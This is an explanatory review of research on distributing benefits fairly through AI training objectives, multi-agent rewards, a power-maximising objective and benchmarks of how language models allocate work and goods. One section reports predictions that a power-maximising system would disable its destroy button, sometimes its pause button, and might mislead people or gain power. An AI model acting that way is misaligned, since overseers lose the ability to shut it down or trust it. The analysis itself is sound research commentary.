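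They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's recommendation beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but left at least one group with no chance of getting its favourite. The proportional method beat a random film 60% of the time, but gave every group at least 49% of its proportional share. It also greatly reduced how much a group could gain by misreporting its preferences. They then used the method to train a small language model to name colours people liked. Its answers beat the original model's 62% of the time, compared with 86% for a standard method, but the worst-served group's fraction of its proportional share rose from zero to 9%.

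The film results show how much proportional treatment can reduce the popularity of recommendations. Someone who thinks a recommendation should please as many people as possible may not want to accept that. On one common view, an answer that beats every alternative by majority vote should always win. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy both this requirement and theirs, and they add a setting that lets a developer move gradually between the two.

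Their method also considers only people's favourites, so the 30% would get b just as often if they gained 0.3 units from it instead of 3. The method treats each recorded choice as part of a fixed ranking. With the random choices assumed earlier, b would win 47.4% of comparisons, so the chatbot would give b that often even though only 30% of users prefer it.

### A few models instead of one

All these compromises assume that everyone has to use the same chatbot. If the chatbot could tell which group a user belonged to, it could give a to the majority and b to the minority, for an average gain of 1.6 units. Everyone would get what they wanted, so no weighting would be necessary. But a separate model for each person needs a lot of data and, for some products, a lot of testing.

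*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents PREC, a method for training the control programs of devices such as powered exoskeletons, which help people to walk. Regulators in the United States require software validation and clinical evaluation for medical versions, so a company couldn't easily get a different program approved for every patient. As a compromise, PREC sorts users into a fixed number of groups with similar preferences and trains one program for each group.

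PREC first learns to represent movements without using anyone's ratings. It then alternates between assigning users to groups and fitting a reward model for each group. Each model also learns a little from users in other groups, so that a small group's model doesn't depend on only a few ratings.

The researchers simulated 30 users, each of whom rated 50 or 100 short movements of a virtual robot as good or bad. They scored the results by average utility, the average among the worst-off 30% of users, and Nash welfare. With three or five groups, PREC did better on all three measures than one shared program or a separate one for each user. This mostly held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the ratings.

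The three measures were useful because an average can hide large differences in outcomes for the worst-off. Removing PREC's two main components lowered average utility for one of the robots from 0.58 to 0.48, but among the worst-off 30% it fell from 0.48 to 0.19.

Each program was trained to maximise its own group's reward, not any of the three measures. The worst-off users did better mainly because they no longer shared a program with users who had different preferences. Separate programs may not work for services with limited capacity, where one group's gain is another's loss. The users were scripts that combined three features of a movement, such as stability and energy use, so the study doesn't show how well the method would sort real patients.

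### Choosing whom to ask

A developer can also apply distributional weights before training, by choosing whose preferences to collect. Human feedback is expensive, so some developers ask a few people and use a language model to predict what others would choose. These predictions are less accurate for some people, who end up poorly represented.

In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat this as a problem of distribution. They score each person by how accurate the training labels about her are, so replacing a bad guess with her real answer raises her score. They then maximise a weighted sum of a concave function of these scores, using a function from the ε family. The developer can also give extra weight to a chosen group.

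The WAPA algorithm estimates how much each possible question would add to this objective, selects the one that would add the most, updates that person's estimated score and repeats. This provably gives the highest possible value of the *estimated* objective. The estimates come from other language models, which may share the same blind spots, so the guarantee doesn't extend to people's real preferences.

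WAPA was tested on simulated people with synthetic preferences, with the stored answers revealed for 20% of comparisons. Models trained on the resulting data closed 75–86% of the gap in average prediction accuracy between models trained only on guesses and models trained only on the stored answers.

Giving a chosen tenth of the people double weight and raising ε from 0 to 6 improved the accuracy of that group's labels by about 4 percentage points, while the overall average fell by at most 0.2. But in the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied the weights and then trained models, each measure of the models' accuracy changed by no more than 0.13 points. Using WAPA to choose informative questions, instead of asking people at random, improved accuracy by at least 0.37 points, so the choice of questions mattered more than the weights.

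An ε of 6 was also less extreme than it sounds. The formula adds 0.5 to everyone's score before applying the curve. In one collection, the average score before any questions was 0.82 overall and 0.77 among the worst-off tenth. With the added 0.5, a small improvement for someone at 0.77 counts only about 25% more than the same improvement for someone at 0.82.

More accurate labels about a person do not necessarily make her life better either. Someone whose preferences are easy to guess may be very badly off, but this objective would give her no priority.

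### Training many agents together

Some developers train groups of AI agents together, each with its own rewards. A well-known early example with a distributional objective was the AI Economist, a 2020 Salesforce research project that trained simulated workers alongside a simulated government that set their taxes. The government's objective was productivity (total income) multiplied by equality (one minus a rescaled Gini coefficient).

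With N people, the rescaling multiplies the Gini coefficient by N/(N − 1), so that it reaches exactly 1 when one person has everything. With this small correction, an extra unit for the best-off person adds nothing to the score in a group of any size. If we apply the formula to Ana, Ben and Chloe's welfare, the score is the total minus the gap between the best off and the worst off, so Plan A scores 30 − 24 = 6, the same as doing nothing (14 − 8).

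A government would need to be careful about adopting tax rates found this way. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these methods depend on accurate simulators and can settle on poor policies without any sign of failure.

Developers can instead give each agent some concern for the others. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) tested this in several games, using agents whose objectives penalized inequality or gave weight to other agents' rewards. Such agents normally need to see each other's rewards, but in this method each agent learns to predict its own rewards and uses those predictions to estimate how well the others are doing. This compares individuals by assuming that the same thing, such as an apple, is worth as much to one agent as to another.

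In the game Clean Up, five agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing if waste fills the river, but agents earn nothing for cleaning it. The researchers tried many training settings and picked one by total points and another by Nash welfare, calculated as roughly the geometric mean of the agents' points. They did the same in Commons Harvest, where seven agents share apples that grow back only if some are left uneaten. The Commons Harvest figures are for one of the inequality-averse learners.

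| Game | Settings picked by | Total points | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Total | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| Clean Up | Nash welfare | 1,353 | 270 | 251 |
| Commons Harvest | Total | 271 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Commons Harvest | Nash welfare | 209 | 30 | 27 |

In Clean Up, choosing the result with the higher Nash welfare over the one with the higher total raised Nash welfare about fourfold and reduced the number of apples by less than 4%. Even that reduction is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the higher total was 316 points either way. No agent was trained to maximize Nash welfare, and the two results come from different kinds of learner. The learner with the higher total could see the other agents' true rewards, while the learner with the higher Nash welfare relied on its own predictions. The comparison therefore shows that a nearly equal division was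 possible with little loss in the total, but not that Nash welfare alone produced it.

In Commons Harvest, picking by Nash welfare cut the total by 23%, to about what agents with no social preferences produce. Mohamed and colleagues call this a failure of the measure. The poorest agent went from almost nothing to 27 points, so the result isn't levelling down. But a control learner that ignored the other agents had both a higher total (302) and a higher Nash welfare (42). A high Nash welfare therefore doesn't show that agents have learned to care about each other.

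In each round of a third game, Escape Room, three of the five agents must lose a point each by pulling a lever so that the other two can leave and collect ten points each. Without a record of earlier rounds, the agents reached the maximum total of 17, but the same three always pulled the lever. When the researchers gave inequality-averse agents a running record of how well everyone had done, the poorest agent went from losing a point per round to gaining about 1.3, but the total fell to about 13. The agents now shared the job but failed to coordinate whose turn it was. Exactly three pulled the lever at the first step only 18% of the time, about as often as if each had decided independently.

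## An objective that spreads power instead of welfare

Every training method discussed so far needs some record of what people prefer or how much they gain. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025, revised August 2026) proposes an objective that needs neither. An AI system with this objective would increase people's *power*, meaning their ability to bring about a wide range of things they might want, and would give extra weight to people who have little of it.

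The system would neither know nor guess what anyone currently wants. Heitzig and Potham leave out actual preferences because these change and behaviour doesn't reliably reveal them. Power in this sense resembles what Sen calls capabilities. But a system built on capabilities would need a list of the ones that matter, which Heitzig and Potham think is hard to compile. Their measure mostly needs a model of what people can do and what would result from it.

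### From goals to bits

A goal is any event that a person might want, such as being in Lisbon on Friday. For each goal, the system estimates how likely the person would be to reach it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and for what other people do. Success counts for slightly less the longer it takes. The result is her capability for that goal, a number between 0 and 1.

This limit is meant to keep utility monsters from dominating the total. Someone who would be ecstatic in Lisbon gets the same 1 as someone who would be mildly pleased there. However, a being can have any number of attainable goals, so one with a million would still have far more power than a human. The later step that combines different people's power protects against such a being.

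A person's own power is

power = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … )

where C₁, C₂ and so on are her capabilities and ζ is a number above 1. The unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the effective number of goals she can choose between. At ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham suggest as a natural choice, some simple cases look like this:

| What she can do | Sum of squared capabilities | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
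| Choose among eight certain outcomes | 8 | 3 |
| Choose between two certain outcomes | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing, and one outcome is certain | 1 | 0 |
| Choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing, and eight outcomes are equally likely | 1/8 | −3 |

Because ζ is above 1, reliable capabilities count for more than uncertain ones. That gives the system a reason to remove uncertainty from people's lives, but it also has odd results. For example, a woman who picks one of the two coin tosses rules out half of the possible outcomes, yet by this measure she has no more power than someone with no choice.

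### Combining people's power

The next formula turns everyone's power into one number:

aggregate power = −log₂(2^(−ξ × Ana's power) + 2^(−ξ × Ben's power) + … )

Each person adds a term that shrinks as her power grows, so the sum inside the brackets measures how powerless people are, and the minus sign reverses it. The number ξ is the inequality aversion. At ξ = 1, the formula gives:

| People's power in bits | Sum in brackets | Aggregate power |
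|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 10 | 1.00098 | −0.0014 |
| 0 and 20 | 1.00000095 | −0.0000014 |
| 1, 1 and 1 | 1.5 | −0.585 |
| 0, 2 and 2 | 1.5 | −0.585 |
| 1, 1 and 10 | 1.00098 | −0.0014 |

Suppose Ana and Ben have one bit of power each, and Ana loses hers. Her term rises from a half to 1. Ben's term also starts at a half, so however much his power grows, his term can't fall by enough to offset her loss. Heitzig and Potham recommend a ξ of at least 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options.

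The formula belongs to the ε family. If we count effective options instead of bits, each person's term is 1 divided by her number of options raised to the power ξ, which gives the same ranking as an ε of 1 + ξ. So ξ = 1 corresponds to ε = 2. Trades become possible when people have more options. With ξ = 1, taking one option from someone who has 20 is an improvement only if another person with 20 gains at least two, or someone with 40 gains at least five.

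The protection is also much weaker when many people gain from one person's loss than when only one does. In the table, three people start with one bit each. If one loses hers, the loss is exactly offset if the other two each go from two options to four. In a larger group, tiny gains per person can be enough. If a million other people have 1,024 options each, a gain of about half an option each outweighs one person's loss of her only choice.

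A higher ξ would prevent this. At ξ = 10, no gain to 1,023 others with two options each could make up for the loss. The 2026 revision concedes that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme and defends it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But at ξ = 1 the formula doesn't guarantee such rights, because enough small gains to others can override them.

### The axioms behind the formula

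The revision derives the formula from a list of axioms. Besides continuity, and the requirement that more power for anyone is an improvement, the main ones are:

| Axiom | Requirement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | It doesn't matter who has which amount of power. | The same curve for everyone |
| Independence | People whose power is the same in two situations don't affect which is better. | A sum of separate terms |
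| Disempowerment focus | Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing. | A term that shrinks to zero as power grows |
| Delay invariance | Reducing all capabilities by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking. | The exponential shape of each term |
| Pigou–Dalton | Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement. | Extra weight for people with little power |
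| Limited trade-off | Some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up. | A ceiling on what one person's gain can add |
| Additivity for one person | Her power over two independent parts of life adds up. | The logarithm outside the sum |

The published proof uses either Pigou–Dalton or limited trade-off, but disempowerment focus makes both unnecessary. If a person's score could rise without limit, an all-powerful newcomer would outweigh everyone else. Disempowerment focus therefore requires the score to level off. Delay invariance allows three kinds of curve, and only one of them levels off.

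Pigou–Dalton is also a stronger requirement here than it was for welfare, because it applies to bits. Suppose Chloe has three bits (eight options) and Ana has one (two options). Moving one bit from Chloe to Ana leaves each with four options and reduces their total from ten to eight. Under the axiom, this is an improvement. Someone who applied the axiom to numbers of options instead could satisfy it with an ε of 0.5, which ranks the change as a loss.

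### Adding a person

Disempowerment focus has the awkward consequence that adding a person with unlimited power leaves the aggregate unchanged, while adding anyone with less power lowers it. In the table, adding a third person with 10 bits to two people with one bit each lowers the aggregate from 0 to −0.0014, even though she has over a thousand options and takes nothing from the others.

When everyone has the same power and ξ is 1, the aggregate equals that power minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of people. Halving the population therefore raises the aggregate by one bit, as much as doubling everyone's options does. With nobody left, the sum is zero and the aggregate is infinite.

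This doesn't mean the system would kill people, because the formulas use a fixed list of humans, and someone who stays on the list after her death has very little power, which lowers the score. But a system that runs for generations also affects who is born, so it needs a rule for changing the list. Heitzig and Potham say only that issues with population ethics might arise in very large contexts, as with any other approach to alignment. The revision suggests reading the aggregate as a measure of disempowerment. That explains why a new person lowers the aggregate, but not why a system should maximise it when the system's actions affect how many people there are. Dividing the sum by the number of people would remove the penalty for adding someone with more power than the rest, but it would introduce the problems that come with averages.

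### Predicted behaviour

The full objective combines people's power at each moment before it combines moments and possible futures, so it evens out power between people at each moment rather than over their whole lives. The system maximises the result only "softly", taking better-scoring actions more often but not always the best one, as a precaution in case the measure omits something important about power.

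The revision proves several results about toy situations with one human, including one about how many options to offer. Suppose a woman gets what she wants 88% of the time from a menu of two options, 60% from a menu of six and 28% from a menu of 20. At ζ = 2, these menus give her 0.63, 1.09 and 0.65 bits, so the system offers six. The revision presents this as a way to avoid overwhelming people. But the best menu for someone who makes fewer mistakes is longer, and she still picks wrongly from it almost half the time.

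Another result is that asking a person to confirm her command can increase her capability. Suppose she gives the wrong command 10% of the time, each step of delay lowers her capability by 1%, and an inconsistent answer restarts the process. Her capability is 0.89 if the system obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks her to confirm once, but a second request lowers it slightly. The 2025 version recommended two requests because it did not count the delay from the final, successful round.

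The system also has a reason to commit in advance to what it will do, for instance by labelling its buttons and sticking to the labels. If the human is perfectly rational and the system fully maximises its objective, committing to the plan it would follow anyway never reduces her power and usually increases it, because she then knows what each button does.

The most worrying result is about switching the system off. In the example, a person can pause the system or destroy it, and has less power without its help. For most settings, the system disables the destroy button, since destroying it would end its help permanently. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if she is too likely to press it or the system is too useful to her. If she has 100 bits of power when the system is running and 90 when it isn't, the system leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she presses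 it at any step is below about one in eleven. The system would therefore be harder to stop if it overestimated its own usefulness, which is when people would most need to stop it.

The other predictions are conjectures. The paper predicts that the system will follow social norms, such as driving on the usual side of the road, and will withhold dangerous tools from people who would probably harm themselves. It also predicts some less welcome behaviour. The system might do research that only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it serves. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if true ones would make it harder for them to coordinate.

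They expect it to share resources equally between two people in most cases, but not when half of a resource is useless. If two people each get half a wheelchair and are left with 0 bits, the sum in brackets is 2. Giving one of them the whole wheelchair raises that person to three bits and reduces the sum to 1.125.

### Experiments with one person and with two

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small simulated grid, where a locked door kept a human from reaching a goal that the robot didn't know about. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The experiment shows that aiming to increase someone's options can produce helpful behaviour, but it didn't test the objective's inequality aversion because there was only one human.

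In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that served one user while a bystander pursued her own goals on the same grid. They measured *empowerment*, or how much a person's actions affect the state of the environment a few steps later. Across 400 random layouts, they trained assistants either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goals. In 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than she had with an assistant that acted at random. The highest figure came from assistants that inferred the user's goals and could freeze the bystander in place.

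Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. Because empowerment is a logarithmic measure, adding it up resembles applying Nash welfare to the number of options each person has. Heitzig and Potham's formula would favour the less powerful person even more strongly. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for how to weight the two people. Their results come from 5-by-5 grids, but they show that protecting one person's power can leave another with less of what she wants.

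### Power without welfare

Someone with plenty of options can still have a bad life. If Ana is in constant pain but can do everything that Chloe can, the objective gives the system no more reason to help Ana than Chloe. Defenders of the objective can reply that options are useful for almost any goal, so Ana could use hers to seek relief without the system having to decide what is good for her.

That reply doesn't help people who can't choose. Suppose a patient will never be able to act again, and eight outcomes are equally likely for her. She has −3 bits of power, so at ξ = 1 she adds as much to the sum as 64 people with eight options each. The system could raise her to 0 bits by making any one of the outcomes certain, including the most painful. If she might recover, the power she would regain is a reason to keep her alive, but the formula still doesn't rank a comfortable outcome above an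 agonising one.

The revision mentions two ways to take people's actual wishes into account again. The system could gradually learn which goals a person is likely to have and give those more weight, or an assistant could serve someone's actual preferences on condition that it doesn't reduce aggregate human power. The condition seems the more promising use of the measure, because it would protect bystanders without treating power as the only thing that matters. It would still need to account for changes in population, since it would be easier to meet if the number of people fell.

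### Which goals count

A choice among 16 flavours of ice cream is worth four bits, and a choice between emigrating and staying is worth one. If the list of goals contains both, someone who can choose only the flavour counts as more powerful than someone who can choose only where to live. The paper acknowledges that some goals come in many more variations than others, and considers treating every possible state of the world as a goal so that nobody has to draw up a list.

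The result then depends on how finely the system's model describes the world. Suppose Ben can travel to Lisbon or stay at home. If the model also records whether it rains, and the odds of rain are even in both places, his four outcomes each have a capability of a half. At ζ = 2, his power drops from one bit to zero, although nothing in his life has changed. If the model instead records which of two coats he wears, his power rises to two bits.

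This is the old problem of comparing people's welfare in another form. At ξ = 1, each extra bit halves a person's term in the sum, so a model that describes Ben's life in more or less detail than Ana's can change whom the system helps. A constant error in one person's figure would not affect choices under Nash welfare, which adds up the bits, but Nash welfare corresponds to ξ = 0, which the axioms exclude.

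The authors also warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models that make the system's results look better than they are, and they call for independent attempts to find such failures. If the model counted options that Ana had never heard of, the system would class her as powerful and give the help to someone else.

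## How language models distribute benefits

When someone asks a chatbot to share out work, medicine or money, its answers favour some people over others. Researchers can look for a pattern in these answers even if the developer never chose a distribution rule.

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 20 language models each play the mayor of a small town. Over about a hundred rounds, the mayor assigns maths problems and factual questions, one at a time, to twelve workers, which are smaller language models of very different ability. Workers earn a commission for each task even if they answer incorrectly, and the mayor can reassign a task after a wrong answer. The mayor is told to allocate tasks fairly and efficiently. After each round, the mayor sees the return on investment, which is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of computing them, and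 the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each worker has received. The benchmark's score is the return multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient.

| Who assigns the tasks | Evenness (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of the workers with the best returns | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
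| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

All 20 models spread the work less evenly than random choice did, and all got a higher return. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are strongly utilitarian and produce severe inequality in exchange for higher productivity.

### Productivity or reputation

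The inequality is clear, but calling it "utilitarian" is questionable. The benchmark measures workers' welfare by the tasks they receive, and every task pays a commission regardless of who gets it. A mayor who cared only about the workers' total welfare would therefore have no reason to favour the strongest. She might even prefer workers who fail, because a second worker then gets paid for the same task. The return measures what the town gets for its money, which matters to a utilitarian only if the answers benefit somebody.

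The models weren't especially productive either. All of them scored lower than both simple rules, and only five scored higher than random choice. Grok 4 was both less even and less productive than the rule that picks whoever has had the fewest tasks.

Part of the explanation is that the mayor starts with each worker's results on standard tests. The number of tasks Grok 4 gave each worker had a correlation of 0.88 with these results, but only 0.26 with the worker's actual returns. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. Favouring workers who test well, regardless of what they produce, creates inequality, but few people would call it utilitarian.

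Shi and colleagues varied the instructions given to ten models. Promising a reward for equal distributions and threatening a penalty for unequal ones each raised evenness by 0.08 on average. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most to the threat, with its evenness rising by 0.23 and its return falling by a quarter. Describing fairness as a value in its own right raised evenness by only 0.02.

When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its evenness fell from 0.59 to about 0.45. They describe this as models becoming more utilitarian when they reason less. But in the detailed results for nine models, the shortest answers raised the return for five models and lowered it for four. Less reasoning mostly made the allocations more unequal but did not reliably make them more productive.

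### Equality in rare-disease cases

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite tendency in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*. They gave 11 models 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases and asked for a single letter, A or B. The two options served different values from medical ethics, such as respecting the patient's wishes, helping the patient, avoiding harm, or justice. When one option served justice, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, depending on the model, which was a higher rate than for any other value.

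Zhao and colleagues divided justice into need, equity (removing barriers that disadvantage some patients), equality and overall benefit. Among these, the models chose equality most often, ahead of need and equity. The researchers worry that models favour equal distribution even when some patients are much sicker than others.

However, "equality" has an unusual meaning here, because it covers whether a therapy costing $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. The sum view may also recommend refusing such a therapy. Suppose the money could either raise a very sick child's welfare from 1 to 11 or give 1,000 patients at 50 an extra 0.05 units each. The second option adds 50 units instead of 10, so a utilitarian would choose it, as would someone who adds up the square roots of welfare. Someone who adds up logarithms would help the child. A model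 that chose the option labelled "equality" in this case would be giving little priority to the worse off.

The label also describes shares of a budget rather than benefits. A patient whose disease costs a hundred times as much to treat may get almost no benefit from an average share.

The cases may explain some of the preference for justice. In about nine out of ten cases involving justice, a committee made the decision, and the models' choices depended heavily on who was deciding. In the three GPT models analysed separately, the odds of choosing the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. GPT-4.1 drafted the cases and was also one of the models tested. Six reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked the cases for realism, but the study has no human answers to compare with the models' choices.

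### Why one model can give both answers

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, provide more direct evidence that the form of the task matters. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models to divide goods among a few people, and compared the models' answers with those people gave to the same problems in an earlier study.

One of their examples divides three goods between two people. The first values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25. The division with the highest total is worth 80 to the first person and 40 to the second. The maximin division is worth 45 to the first and 65 to the second. An exactly equal division, worth 35 to each, is also possible, but it leaves one good unused and makes both people worse off than the maximin division does.

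People often choose the division with the smallest gap between shares. When the models had to work out the fairest division themselves, they rarely chose this division unless it was also free of envy, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's share. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose the fairest division from a list, they consistently picked the equal one. When the instructions didn't mention fairness, the models chose the division with the highest total benefit.

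A model can recognise an equal division as fair and still not produce one, because finding it may require comparing many combinations. Choosing from a list of options avoids most of those comparisons. A model acting as mayor has to construct a distribution over a hundred rounds, while a model answering a medical case only has to pick one of the lettered options.

Inequality can also be harder for the decision-maker to notice when it builds up over many decisions. If the mayor has handed out 100 tasks and the Gini coefficient is 0.5, giving one more task to the busiest worker raises the coefficient by only about 0.004. A model could choose the stronger worker each time for a small gain in productivity, and end up with a distribution it would never have chosen from a list of final distributions. In the medical cases, the whole conflict between equality and total benefit is visible in a single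 decision.

### One kidney and two patients

All 20 models in the mayor study date from 2025, and those that Hosseini and Khanna tested are older. Newer models also treat people equally when the choice is simple, at least in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), which tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In the simple choice, two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has damaged her health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. The model can give the kidney to either patient or decide at random.

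In an earlier study with the same questions, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit. Reasoning models did so 9.4% of the time, and other models 24.7%. Most models chose at random almost every time. Models and people both rated responsibility for the habit at about 4.4 out of 5, but models thought it much more unfair to base the decision on the habit (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9 for people). Changing the wording of the random option made no real difference, and the models also mostly chose at random in cases about lung cancer and hip replacement.

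Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.4 mini were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout nearly always chose the patient without the habit, and GPT-5.4 mini gave the kidney to the other patient about a fifth of the time, which people hardly ever did. Some models' choices also depended on what the patient with the habit had known. Without extended reasoning, they favoured the patient without the habit 37.4% of the time if the other had known the risk, and 12.6% if she had no easy way to find out. People's answers differed very little between these two cases.

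Temkin holds that a disadvantage someone has knowingly brought on herself isn't unfair, which gives most people's choice a philosophical defence. The models' choice looks more like Diamond's "fair shake", but it is nearly useless for estimating ε. The two patients are otherwise identical, so the total and the distribution of welfare are the same whichever of them gets the kidney. Someone who maximises total welfare can therefore decide at random without losing anything, and so can someone who favours the worst off.

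### Judging one's own share

The closest comparison between models and people tests how they judge their own shares, so it provides little evidence of how they would divide things among others. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions that 150 people had answered. In a typical question, you and three other pirates share ten items. The items are worth $236 to you in total, and your share is worth $73. This is more than a quarter of the total, but another pirate's share might be worth more to you. You then say whether you find your share acceptable or want to swap.

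The models matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. People disagreed with one another, so no model could have matched them all. More advanced models didn't match people's answers more often. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest, scored 61%, while the much smaller Phi-4 scored 67%.

Most models were stricter than people about which shares they accepted. People accepted 80% of the shares that met one of three common standards of fairness when they saw only their own items, and 86% when they saw everyone's. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 33% and 19%, respectively. A model like this, if used to negotiate for someone, might turn down deals that person would have been happy with.

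When a swap would have left neither pirate worse off, every model made it more than 80% of the time, while people made it less than half the time. Some people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. The models' choices fit a preference for higher totals, but they also fit self-interest, since the model was playing one of the pirates.

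One model appears more generous in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that Google's Gemma avoids having more than the other player more strongly than it avoids having less, whereas people usually show the reverse. This result covers only one model, but it is a reason not to call models selfish because of a few swaps.

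Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models. When the models were asked whether a share was acceptable, their reasoning mostly compared it with an equal share or with what others had. When they were asked whether to swap shares, their reasoning was mostly about their own gain, except when no one else had a better share. So a company could unknowingly change its system's standard of fairness by rewording a question.

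### What behaviour can't show about training

None of these results shows what objective a developer trained a model on. Neuman points out that a model might recommend redistribution because it applies Rawls's difference principle, because it maximises expected welfare, or because training rewarded answers that sound equitable, and the recommendation would read the same in each case. He suggests testing models at each stage of training to see when a tendency appears, and using invented groups such as "Orins" and "Belans" in the tests so that a model can't rely on familiar associations with rich and poor or with particular races.

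The studies here mostly compare finished models with one another or with people, so they can't show where the models' preference for equal treatment comes from. Hosseini and colleagues argue that training on human feedback doesn't fully explain the kidney results, because the models call the alternative to choosing at random unfair, and they choose at random even more consistently when they reason for longer. But training that rewarded equal treatment could also have taught the models to defend it, and to do so at greater length, so this evidence doesn't rule out training as the full explanation.

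A model trained on a known objective can behave in ways that don't resemble it. Han and colleagues trained two models to imitate the human answers about pirates. One of them, Phi-4, improved on some questions, but mainly by giving the most common answer each time. Someone who saw only its answers might conclude that its developers had chosen one strict standard, when they had used the answers of people who disagreed.

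The example with three goods could test a model's distributional weights if we treat its values as welfare. The division worth 80 and 40 is best at any ε up to about 2, and the one worth 45 and 65 is best above that. The division worth 35 each is not best at any ε. A model's choice would therefore narrow down its implied weighting, provided the model made the same choice when it had to construct the division itself and when the prompt left out the word "fair".

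Researchers could also compare the principle a model endorses with the distribution it picks. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) adapts an experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer for AI agents. In the original, students ranked four principles for distributing income: the highest minimum, the highest average, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and the highest average with a limit on inequality. The students saw the incomes each principle would produce, and after they chose one, a random draw assigned them an income from its distribution. An AI agent has no use for the income, so its choice would show which principle it follows in that setting, but not what it would accept if it had something to lose.
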